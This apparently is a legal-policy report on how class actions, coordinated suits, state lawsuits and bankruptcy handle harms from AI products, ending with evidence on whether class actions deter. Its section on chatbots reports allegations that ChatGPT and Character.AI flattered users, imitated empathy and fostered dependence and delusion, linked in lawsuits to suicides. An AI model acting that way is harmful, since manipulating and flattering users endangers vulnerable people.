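The Munich case shows the need for a working system. The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February 2026, and Google told them to use an online form, which they did. Eight days after the email, a search still produced much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Because an engineer can't simply find and delete a false sentence in a language model, the company may have to filter the model's answers or correct the material it retrieves, then test many versions of the question.

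American courts are reluctant to forbid speech before anyone has proved it false. California's Supreme Court held in 2007 that a judge may ban the repetition of statements found defamatory at trial, but a system for correcting chatbot statements would act on complaints that no court had examined. A corrupt official could use it to remove accurate reports. An order to publish corrections raises another problem because in 1974 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had attacked. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to a chatbot's answers. Credit bureaus already have to investigate disputed entries, which suggests that a correction duty can work for factual records about private people.

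Defamation law also gives judges little basis for designing such a system, because its usual remedy is money. A settlement would be more realistic, since a company can agree to changes that a court might refuse to order. But a company has little reason to agree unless it also fears a damages claim.

### A law with fixed damages

A legislature could set fixed damages for each person an AI product falsely accuses of a crime. At $1,000 each, the 10,000 people in the example could claim $10 million without proving their losses. In federal court, the TransUnion decision would still limit the award to the roughly 4,100 people for whom the accusations about them reached someone else, or $4.1 million. State courts do not have to apply the federal standing rule.

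The Constitution would still limit what the law could do. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the Supreme Court held that states cannot impose liability for defamation without fault, and that a private person who proves only negligence can be compensated only for actual injury. A fixed sum for people who have shown no loss closely resembles the presumed damages that the Court was trying to prevent. The justices feared that juries would use such awards to punish unpopular opinions, and a sum multiplied across thousands of people could discourage even more lawful speech.

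The Court relaxed the rule in 1985 for statements on matters of purely private concern. The case involved a credit report, sent to five subscribers, that wrongly said a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. A fixed-damages law would therefore be safest for statements such as those in an AI background check of a private person. It would be most vulnerable for accusations of crime or political misconduct, which are often matters of public concern and can do the most damage.

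A narrower law could make the fixed sum payable only if a company repeats a false accusation after receiving clear proof that it is wrong. This would come closer to the actual-malice standard and answer much of the free-speech objection, though the company's employees would still have to understand the proof and have a reasonable chance to act on it. Complaints to the company would also identify the class members. But the law would compensate only people who discovered and reported the accusation, not those who never learned why an employer or landlord stopped replying.

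## Chatbots accused of manipulating their users

Survivors and bereaved families allege that ChatGPT and Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, drew people into dependence, delusion and in some cases suicide. They have filed separate lawsuits, even when their claims concern the same version of the same model. The proposed class actions against OpenAI are mostly about privacy and children's data, and could succeed without compensating anyone for the alleged manipulation.

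### Flattery, intimacy and dependence

In November 2025 lawyers asked a California court to coordinate eight suits against OpenAI. In their petition, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT stored intimate details from earlier conversations, imitated human empathy, flattered users, affirmed their feelings and pressed them to keep talking. They also allege that it could take the place of friends because it was available at any hour. Most of these features have an ordinary use, since memory saves people from repeating themselves and a friendly tone makes software pleasant. But the plaintiffs allege that together the features fostered psychological dependence, and that OpenAI released them without proper testing or warnings.

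All eight suits concern GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and alleged injuries from April 2025 onward. That month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too flattering. The withdrawal helps the plaintiffs show that the company knew about the problem and could change the model's behaviour, although the alleged injuries continued afterward.

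Five of the eight users died by suicide, the youngest at 16. The other three survived what their lawyers call AI-related delusional disorder. Many more people may have suffered minor harms, such as losing sleep or acting on a bad idea that a chatbot had praised. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week, and that a similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people in each group. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed any of them, because people in distress also turn to it for help.

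A claim over a death may be worth millions of dollars, so a lawyer can afford to take it as an individual case. A subscriber who slept badly for a month has a claim worth less than the cost of suing over it, so she would need a class action. But she and the other class members would each find it hard to prove that the chatbot caused their trouble.

### Amchem and the trouble with injury classes

In Amchem v. Windsor, the asbestos case, the Supreme Court reinforced the 1966 drafters' doubts about mass accidents. Twenty companies had negotiated a settlement with possibly millions of people who had been exposed to their asbestos but had not yet sued. The Court held that shared exposure and interest in fair compensation did not satisfy predominance. Class members had encountered different products for different lengths of time. Some had cancer and others had no symptoms. Smoking complicated the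 question of cause, and the law varied between states.

Their interests also conflicted. Sick people wanted generous payments immediately, while healthy people needed a fund that would last for decades. The Court thought each group should have had its own representatives, and the Seventh Circuit later applied that principle to the Clearview settlement.

Under Amchem, a judge approving a class settlement need not ask whether a trial would be manageable, but must still find that common questions predominate and that the class is adequately represented. The Court accepted that some mass injuries with a single cause might qualify for class treatment, but it urged caution where individual stakes are high and class members' circumstances differ greatly.

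Chatbot injuries vary at least as much as asbestos injuries. A jury would have to read months of conversations, then consider the user's health, family and other troubles, and whether she would have come to harm anyway. In its answer to the suit by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had urged their son more than 100 times to seek help. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), by contrast, relies on what GPT-4o wrote to another user in the days before her death. Saved conversations give each family unusually detailed evidence, but that evidence may reveal little about another family's case.

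One user's conversations with a chatbot can lead to two separate cases. A man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly because of ChatGPT. Her estate sued in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. In April 2026, a federal judge let the federal suit proceed because of "substantial doubt" that the state suit would resolve its claims, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*.

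Families may not want a class action either. Class counsel would control the case, and a settlement would use a formula to set the payment for a child's death. Rule 23 requires judges to consider class members' interest in controlling their own claims, and that interest is strongest when someone has died.

### The Character.AI settlements

Megan Garcia filed the first of the Character.AI suits in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in central Florida, let most of the case proceed. She declined at that stage to treat text "strung together by an LLM" as protected speech. She also allowed product-liability claims about the app's design, rather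 than the ideas its characters expressed. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* discusses her ruling on speech.

Conway's reasoning could help other plaintiffs, but it does not bind other judges, and no appeals court reviewed it because the case settled. Character.AI and Google, which had rehired the start-up's founders, agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several families' suits, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* emphasises that there was no class, no fund for the public and no claim form. Other users therefore received nothing from the settlements and did not give up any legal claims of their own.

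The company had already announced in autumn 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. That change probably protected more teenagers than the private payments did.

### One judge for the ChatGPT cases

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that the cases against OpenAI, by then twelve, be coordinated. One judge manages the evidence and legal arguments for all of them, but each plaintiff keeps her own claim and can have her own trial. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees and 15 experts. Without coordination, each employee could be questioned twelve times for much the same testimony.

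The petition asserted that common issues "predominate", but coordination is much easier to obtain than class certification. The lawyers cited a California appeals ruling on 600 breast-implant suits, which involved different manufacturers, designs and injuries. The appeals court still favoured coordination because it would make preparing for trial more efficient, and the judge could separate out unusual cases.

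OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the mother's estate in the murder case. The Raines had sued first and had good reason to fear delay, because Murphy's order paused all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to the group. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group involved in many of the cases, filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the others.

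Judges in such proceedings often hold test trials, also called bellwether trials, of a few representative cases. The verdicts do not bind anyone else, but they help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. If four juries awarded $8 million, $4 million, nothing and nothing, lawyers might start from the average of $3 million for a similar case and adjust for its facts. Because the method depends on injuries serious enough to justify an individual trial, it does not help someone with a $50 loss.

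### What a class could sue over instead

Lawyers can avoid relying on individual injuries by suing over something that happened to every user in the same way, but each such claim leaves out much of the manipulation.

| Basis of the claim | What class members would share | What would go uncompensated |
|---|---|---|
| The company misdescribed a paid product | Its advertising and prices | Dependence, delusion and self-harm, and anything suffered by users of the free version |
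| The company took children's data | The terms of use and the sign-up button | What the chatbot told the children, and all harm to adults |
| The company let outsiders read or track conversations | Its privacy statements and tracking code | Everything the chatbot wrote |
| The company broke California's companion-chatbot law | A missing notice or safeguard | Manipulation that the law permits, and injuries before 2026 |

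Subscribers could argue, like Google's device buyers, that they paid too much because of a false promise, in this case that the chatbot was safe. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and customers who knew the risks would have paid $18. Each would have lost $24 in a year, and five million subscribers would have lost $120 million. But the family of a subscriber who died would receive the same $24 as one who used the chatbot for recipes, and if the person who died had used the free version, the family would receive nothing.

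Subscribers would also need to show that the company made much the same promise to all of them. Existing complaints about OpenAI's promises concern other matters. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users say the company misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that a California business owner has sued over ChatGPT's supposed reliability as a source of legal advice.

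### Children who clicked "Continue"

A mother in Hawaii sued OpenAI on 13 October 2026 on behalf of her children, aged 12 and 16. The proposed class covers everyone in the United States who, since November 2022, accepted ChatGPT's terms of use before turning 18 and then gave it any data. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI collected health details, photographs and voice recordings from children and used them to train its models without effective parental consent.

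A minor in California can usually cancel a contract, but it is valid until she does. A few kinds of contract are void from the start, including those in which a minor delegates power or deals in personal property outside her immediate possession or control. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT's terms belong in this group. If they are right, a single ruling would remove the terms, including the arbitration clause, for the whole class. If the terms are an ordinary contract, OpenAI can argue that each child was bound until she cancelled, and a court might have to examine what each child did.

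OpenAI's terms specify California law, but the plaintiffs can hardly rely on a clause in a contract they call void. To apply California law to children in every state, they will need another reason, perhaps that OpenAI made its decisions at its California headquarters. Judge Lin accepted a similar argument against Workday.

It may also be hard to identify the class members. The complaint includes children who entered a false age, so OpenAI's records may list a 14-year-old as an adult. Her parents would probably have to swear to her age, though a birth certificate is much easier to find than proof that Siri was activated by mistake.

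The plaintiffs want OpenAI to give up what it gained, including "an equity stake in OpenAI, or the cash value thereof". They compare the data to grapes that a thief has made into wine, and argue that the victim should receive the value of the wine. They put OpenAI's worth at more than $1 trillion. If a court attributed 0.1 percent of that to children's data, five million children would share $1 billion, or $200 each on average. That percentage would be hard to work out because OpenAI also trained its models on huge amounts of text from other sources.

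The complaint proposes dividing the award in proportion to the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that each child supplied. A girl who did years of homework with ChatGPT might therefore receive far more than a boy whom it harmed in three weeks. The legal claim would be the same if ChatGPT had given every child excellent advice. If the case settles, the judge should make sure the release covers only claims about data, so that a family does not give up a claim over a suicide attempt in exchange for $200.

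### Fixed damages and SB 243

Some class actions use privacy statutes with fixed damages. In Couture v. OpenAI, a San Diego woman alleges that tracking code in ChatGPT sent users' questions and identities to Meta and Google, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026). Her proposed class includes every US resident who has visited ChatGPT's website. The plaintiff in a similar case, Lim v. OpenAI, seeks $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss (Top Class Actions, 2026). At $5,000 each, even ten million users would have claims totaling $50 billion, and the amount per user would not depend on how sensitive their questions were.

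California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with manipulation. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must maintain and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is AI.

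A person injured by a violation can sue for the greater of her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees and an injunction. If a company sent no reminders at all, the same evidence would prove a violation for every known minor who chatted long enough to be due a reminder. For 100,000 minors, damages of $1,000 each would total $100 million. A court would have to decide whether a teenager who missed three reminders has suffered one violation or three, a problem Illinois also faced with fingerprint scans.

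But the California law, unlike the Illinois one, requires an "injury in fact" that resulted from the violation. Each teenager may therefore have to explain how the lack of a reminder harmed her. If reminded, one might have gone to bed, while another might have dismissed the message and kept chatting. A class would be easier to certify if judges treated the loss of the required information as an injury in itself.

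The law also permits most of the behaviour the plaintiffs call manipulative. A chatbot can flatter a lonely adult for eight hours a day if its operator makes the required disclosures and has a suicide protocol. Legislators removed an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards designed to keep users engaged. OpenAI can also argue that a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT is not a companion chatbot, though the definition depends partly on what the software can do. The law came too late for the 2025 injuries that led to the first ChatGPT suits.

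### Suits by the states

Attorneys general can sue without certifying a class, and a user's arbitration clause does not bind them. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints but filed in separate state courts (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas has also sued (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users.

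The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They can use the flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence of how the product worked, without proving how it affected each resident. Florida also alleges that users have lost critical-thinking skills, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Hardly any private plaintiff could prove that harm. The states' suits therefore address the slight and widespread effects of manipulation better than the proposed class actions do.

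State lawsuits may not compensate people harmed by chatbots. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. The penalty would be $500,000 if a court counted 50 misleading advertisements as violations, or $1 billion if it counted 100,000 misled users. Civil penalties usually go to the state, so a resident whose son became delusional would still have to bring her own suit.

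### The social-media trials as a model

Litigation over social-media addiction is on a much larger scale. Families, school districts, Native American tribes and attorneys general have brought thousands of claims against Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. Crowell's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* describes how Judges Carolyn Kuhl, in Los Angeles state court, and Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in federal court, prepared test trials in parallel. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that in March 2026 juries in California and New Mexico found social-media companies liable for harm to young users.

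That August, Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general that Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark. In their view, the new suits against OpenAI include many of the same claims, including false promises of safety, addictive design and the collection of children's data. The March verdicts probably gave Meta a reason to settle, although the timing does not prove it. If OpenAI loses one of the coordinated San Francisco cases, that could likewise strengthen the states' position, even if no court certifies a class.

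Section 230 should be a weaker defence in the ChatGPT cases than in the social-media cases, because OpenAI's own model wrote the messages. Social-media companies can argue that other people wrote the harmful posts, so the plaintiffs suing them focus on features such as endless scrolling. But OpenAI is under less pressure to settle all the chatbot suits together, because there are dozens of them rather than thousands. Coordinated litigation is also slow. The federal social-media cases were coordinated in 2022, and the first test trial in either court was set for January 2026. At that pace, a jury would not hear a coordinated ChatGPT case until about 2029.

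### When the company cannot pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It cited potential liability in lawsuits as one cause, but it was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports.

Filing for bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company. People with claims must then submit them to the bankruptcy court by a deadline. Lenders with security over the company's assets are paid first, then the costs of the bankruptcy and certain priority debts. Injured users normally share whatever remains with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. A family that has settled but not been paid is usually an unsecured creditor too.

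Smirks and Pangs won the Character.AI platform at auction in December with a bid worth more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the winning bid was cash (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*), so the two deals would bring in $44.7 million in cash. If secured lenders and other priority creditors took $30 million of it and everyone else were owed $100 million, the remaining $14.7 million would pay less than 15 cents on the dollar, and a family with a $5 million claim would receive $735,000. A class action would not have increased these payments, because certifying a class adds claimants but no money.

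The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer could run the same chatbots without being liable for what they did before the sale. The court approved the notice on 4 November, and objections to the sale were due two weeks later. A teenager who only later connects her illness with the chatbot may find that the old company has no money left and that she has no claim against the buyer. Her best argument would be that she never had proper notice of the sale. In 2016, a federal appeals court accepted that argument from drivers whose cars had a faulty ignition switch that General Motors had not disclosed before its bankruptcy sale.

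Attorneys general had more influence over the sale than scattered users could have had. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 of them tried to block it over the privacy of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Under the winning bid, the buyer will get the AI models but no under-18 accounts or associated data. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company may have built those models from data it had no right to use. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

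Injured users may still be able to sue Google, which can afford to pay. Character.AI's bankruptcy does not automatically protect other companies. In a 2024 case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy plan generally cannot release claims against parties that are not bankrupt without the claimants' consent. But Google says it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models, so each plaintiff would have to prove that Google shares the blame.

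## Do class actions deter? The evidence

Injured users may recover little from Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and the vast majority of Siri's users received nothing from Apple's settlement. They would have been better off if the fear of a lawsuit had led the companies to prevent the harm, an effect lawyers call deterrence. When small losses are spread over many people, deterrence may matter more than compensation. A payment of $8.02 does little for anyone, but having to make millions of them might make a company more careful. Most of the evidence on deterrence comes from price-fixing and shareholder lawsuits, and hardly any of it concerns AI.

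### When prevention is cheaper than a lawsuit

In theory, a company takes a precaution if doing so costs less than it would save in expected payments. The expected payment is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount.

Suppose a flaw in a model will cost a million people $50 each, and fixing it would cost $10 million. If the company is sure to pay the full $50 million, it will fix the flaw. If victims discover and prove only one such flaw in ten, the expected payment is $5 million, and the company saves money by leaving the flaw alone. To make the fix worthwhile, courts would have to award more than $100 million in each proven case, over twice the actual loss. Without a class action, hardly anyone would sue over $50, so the expected payment would be close to zero.

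Harm from AI often goes undetected. A job applicant, for example, may never learn that software scored her. Fixed damages for each victim can make up for this, but they can also deter too much. If a company's AI would cause a million people $50 million in total losses, damages of $1,000 each would come to $1 billion. With a one-in-ten chance of paying, the company would expect to pay $100 million, so it might spend $80 million to prevent the $50 million loss, or withdraw a useful feature. With a one-in-200 chance, it would expect to pay only $5 million, and the same law would deter too little. Legislators can't choose the right sum without some idea of how often victims succeed in claiming it.

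A company also can't lose more than it has. Clearview was worth about $225 million, so a claim for $5 billion was hardly more of a threat to it than a claim for $500 million. The Illinois biometric law had been in force for nine years when Clearview's founders started the business.

In *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?* (2022), Vanderbilt law professor Brian Fitzpatrick answers two common objections to the theory that class actions deter. Critics argue that executives ignore the risk of a class action because shareholders pay, often years later. Anthropic, for example, settled in 2025 over downloads that began in 2021. Fitzpatrick replies that companies can delay executives' pay or award them shares that vest over time. He adds that if executives ignored such costs, customer boycotts wouldn't work either.

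Critics also argue that companies can't predict which decisions will lead to class actions. Linda Simard, in *A View from Within the Fortune 500*, asked the chief lawyers of America's 500 largest companies about this. Fitzpatrick reports that for some kinds of class action, over 90 percent of answers described a moderate or high ability to predict the suit. For suits based on a novel legal theory, the figure was 25 percent. The lawyers were judging their own foresight after the event, so they probably overstated it. Many AI suits rest on novel theories, such as the claim that Workday acted as its customers' agent, so their deterrent effect may be weak until courts have settled the law.

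Bad publicity can add to the cost of a lawsuit. Gold (2016), in *Compensation's Role in Deterrence*, argues that the public cares whether victims receive anything, so the damage to a defendant's reputation depends partly on whether the settlement pays them. If he is right, low claims rates could weaken deterrence even when the defendant pays the full settlement.

### Studies of companies that faced class actions

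Lawsuits can deter the company that was sued from continuing a practice (specific deterrence) or deter other companies from starting it (general deterrence). General deterrence is much harder to measure because researchers have to estimate how much misconduct would have happened without the threat of a lawsuit. Fitzpatrick found five studies that support the general deterrent effect of class actions and one with evidence against it.

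| Subject | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White bread, 1965–1976 | Price markups as the government's antitrust budget rose and fell | A bigger budget reduced markups only from 1972, when bakers also faced class actions |
| Foreign companies, around 2010 (two studies) | Disclosure before and after a Supreme Court ruling shielded some of them from American shareholder class actions | They disclosed less once the threat had gone |
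| Companies at high and low risk of shareholder class actions, 1996–2010 | How much they told investors about their risks | High-risk companies disclosed more, in more readable language |
| Companies whose neighbours or competitors faced a shareholder class action, 1997–2008 | Manipulation of reported earnings | Less manipulation after the suit |
| American and Canadian companies | Disclosure under the stricter American law and under Canadian law | More disclosure in Canada |

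The studies of foreign companies have the most convincing design, because a court suddenly removed the threat of class actions for reasons unrelated to how those companies behaved. But the studies measured how much the companies disclosed, and a company can disclose a lot and still deceive its shareholders.

The bread study is less conclusive. It found that class settlements were almost ten times as large as government fines, which makes its explanation plausible. But in the early 1970s the federal government also imposed price controls, and wheat prices rose sharply. Either could have affected markups.

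Fitzpatrick gives the Canadian study little weight because countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of lawsuits. That is reasonable, but industries differ too, and a software company may disclose more than a lower-risk business for reasons other than lawsuits. The researchers partly answered this by showing that the gap in disclosure narrowed after regulators made the disclosures compulsory in 2005. Fitzpatrick's introduction overstates the evidence on class actions by calling it "uncontroverted", since he later describes the contrary study. An endowment of the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, supported the paper's publication.

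Research on other lawsuits generally suggests that they deter harm, but the findings are more mixed. Fitzpatrick cites findings that drunk-driving deaths fell where bartenders became liable for their customers' accidents. Some researchers found that reducing doctors' malpractice liability led to more deaths, while others found no effect on patients. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that industries facing more liability for their products spent more on product research, but that the effect may fade or reverse if liability grows too large.

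### Who gets paid, and what changes

The two largest official studies mostly measured whether settlements paid people, which is a different question from whether companies behaved better.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) covers 149 consumer settlements. The agency ordered seven large settlement administrators to hand over data on their biggest cases, mainly from 2013 to 2015. Where people had to file claims, the median claims rate was 9 percent. The rate was only 4 percent when cases were weighted by the number of people notified, because a smaller share of people claimed in very large cases. The rate averaged about 10 percent when administrators mainly mailed a full notice with a claim form, 6 percent with postcards and 3 percent with emails. The agency warns that the method of notice may not explain the difference, since a company that has everyone's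 postal address may also have a closer relationship with its customers.

By these standards, the claims rate of roughly 2.7 percent among eligible Siri users is fairly normal for a huge case, while the Anthropic settlement's 91.3 percent is extraordinarily high. Payment size may explain less of that gap than one would expect, because the FTC found no significant relationship between the typical payment and the claims rate. But the median payment in its sample was $69, and few cases offered anything close to $3,000. In a separate online survey, only about 40 percent of respondents understood from a sample email what they had to do to get a refund.

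The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau studied banks, lenders and debt collectors. Its summary of the 2015 study, on GovInfo, covers 419 federal class settlements approved between 2008 and 2012. They offered about $2.7 billion, including $644 million in non-cash benefits. In the cases with enough data, about 34 million people were due about $1.1 billion in cash, or roughly $32 each. The median claims rate was 8 percent, but more than a third of the settlements that gave class members cash paid at least some of them automatically.

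The Bureau has less evidence on conduct. Fifty-three of the settlements, about one in eight, required the company to change its business practices beyond obeying the law. Fitzpatrick had earlier examined every class settlement in the federal courts over two years and found that nearly a quarter required some change in behaviour. The Bureau's narrower definition may explain part of the difference. A promise in a settlement is evidence of specific deterrence only if the company keeps it, and it is not evidence that other companies were deterred.

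The settlements over bank overdraft fees came closer to testing deterrence. Many banks had processed customers' card payments out of order so that more payments triggered a fee. Fitzpatrick, an expert witness in several of the cases, reports that settlements forbade the practice. The Bureau found that 18 banks settled, making nearly $1 billion available to more than 28 million people, while five others got the cases against them dismissed by invoking arbitration clauses. If those five kept reordering payments after the others had stopped, that would be good evidence that the lawsuits changed conduct.

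### Illinois as a natural experiment

Illinois is a better comparison for technology companies because its residents can sue over the collection of face scans and fingerprints, which carries less legal risk in most other states.

In January 2018 Google released a feature that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings. Google confirmed that it was unavailable in Illinois and Texas but would not explain why, according to Identity Week's *Google blocks face match in states with biometric laws*. Matthew Kugler, a law professor who had studied Illinois's biometric law, told KERA News (2018) that Google had disabled the feature deliberately. Gizmodo's *The Very Good Reason Why You Can't Get That Google Art* reported that a doorbell made by Google's sister company Nest also lacked face recognition in Illinois. A lawyer at a firm suing Facebook over face recognition thought Google was being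 "overly cautious" about the selfies.

Google withheld Art Selfie in Texas as well as Illinois, even though only the attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric law. Hyperallergic's *Why Google's Art Selfie App Doesn't Work in Texas and Illinois* notes that the feature seemed to work in Washington, which also had a biometric law. If class actions were the only serious threat, Google would probably have withheld the feature only in Illinois. Google more likely considered how much it might have to pay anyone, including a state. Texas allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and Washington's law excludes data generated from photographs.

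Woodrow Hartzog argues in *BIPA* that only private lawsuits seem able to deter companies from abusing biometric data. He points out that Facebook's share price rose 2 percent after the FTC announced a $5 billion privacy fine in 2019. But investors already expected a fine of about that size, so the rise is poor evidence that the fine didn't hurt Facebook.

Hartzog's stronger example is Clearview. In May 2020, with lawsuits pending, the company told a court that it was cancelling the accounts of all non-government customers and cited the Illinois law as the reason. The timing and stated motive make this a convincing case of specific deterrence. But Clearview had already scraped billions of photographs, so the law had failed as general deterrence.

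Facebook's case is harder to interpret. In November 2021, eight months after a judge approved its $650 million settlement, the company announced that it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation. The settlement probably mattered, but Facebook was also under an FTC order and faced a scandal over documents leaked by a former employee. Because it closed the system worldwide, nobody can compare Illinois with anywhere else. A better comparison came in 2024, when the company, by then called Meta, began using face recognition to catch fraudulent advertisements that showed celebrities. It left out Illinois and Texas, so the laws there also kept residents from getting a tool that might have protected them.

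Most companies can take the simpler option of asking for consent. Employers account for most of the suits, and an employer with a fingerprint clock can comply by having each worker sign a form and publishing a policy on keeping and deleting the data. In Rosenbach, the Illinois Supreme Court expected the cost of complying to be insignificant. Hartzog doubts that consent screens protect people much, because companies can design them so that users click "I Agree" without thinking. Counting new consent screens would therefore overstate how much the law had changed what companies do with faces.

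Many companies failed to comply, which is surprising if compliance is so cheap. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 909 suits filed in federal court between 2015 and September 2024. Filings rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020, after the Rosenbach ruling made it easier to sue. The figures don't prove that the law failed to deter, because plaintiffs have five years to sue and many of the suits may have concerned old violations. The law was also largely dormant before 2015, so employers had little reason to worry about it.

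Suits later fell just as sharply, from 427 filings in 2024 to 150 in 2025, after the state limited damages to one recovery per person. The figures come from a count by the law firm Duane Morris, reported in TMA News' *Illinois’ Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*. The simpler explanation for the drop is that the cases had become less profitable for lawyers, though companies may have improved their practices.

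No published study appears to have measured companies' conduct directly. Researchers could compare the face-scanning features and consent forms that the same companies offered in Illinois and neighbouring Indiana, before and after the 2019 ruling and the 2024 amendment. If companies asked for consent more often in Illinois after 2019 but not in Indiana, class actions would be a likely cause.

### After the Anthropic settlement

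In early September 2025, days after agreeing to settle, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors who valued it at $183 billion. Its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. The $1.5 billion settlement equalled about 30 percent of a year's revenue but 0.8 percent of the company's value.

Whether piracy paid off for Anthropic depends on what the books were worth to it. If Anthropic could have bought them for $30 each, the 482,460 listed books would have cost about $14.5 million, roughly a hundredth of the settlement, and all seven million files would have cost $210 million, a seventh of it. But downloading the books gave the company a large collection in 2021 and 2022, long before it began buying and scanning. If that head start accounted for even 1 percent of the company's value, it was worth $1.83 billion, more than the settlement. A competitor might conclude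 that piracy was worth the risk, although a jury could have awarded far more.

The clearest change in how Anthropic obtained books came before the Bartz lawsuit. Judge Alsup's fair-use order quotes a company record suggesting that Anthropic had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired a former Google executive to find another source, and it soon began buying millions of printed books. Before Bartz and her fellow plaintiffs sued that August, other authors had already brought proposed class actions against OpenAI and Meta. This is some of the best evidence of general deterrence in any AI case, because the record includes a reason for the change. The effect was only partial, since Anthropic kept the pirated files.

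Licensing is harder to connect with the settlement. Publishers were already selling licences before it. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal that paid $5,000 for three years' use of a book, split equally between author and publisher, and The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025. In the autumn after the settlement, Universal Music and Warner Music reached licensing deals with the AI music company Udio, and Warner reached one with its competitor Suno. Those deals ended lawsuits that the record companies had brought on their own behalf, not class actions. Alsup's ruling also gave developers a reason to stop downloading pirated books but little reason to pay for licences, because it allowed them to buy a printed copy, scan it and train on it.

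The settlement may have encouraged plaintiffs more than it deterred developers. On 5 September 2025, the day its terms became public, two authors filed a proposed class action accusing Apple of training on pirated books. In January 2026 music publishers sued Anthropic for more than $3 billion, alleging that it had pirated songbooks and lyrics. New suits make future piracy riskier, but most concern past copying. Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's training data, so they can't tell whether piracy has become less common.

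### The case that class actions cost too much

Business groups argue that Illinois shows the danger of excessive deterrence. *Updates to Illinois Biometric Privacy Law Too Small a Step* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, says that companies have limited the technology they offer in the state or left it. The first claim has some support, since Google has withheld a selfie feature there and Meta has withheld a fraud protection feature. These examples don't settle whether the law overdeters, because a resident who values control over her face may be glad to do without the selfie feature. The loss of fraud protection is harder to defend, especially if users would gladly have consented to it.

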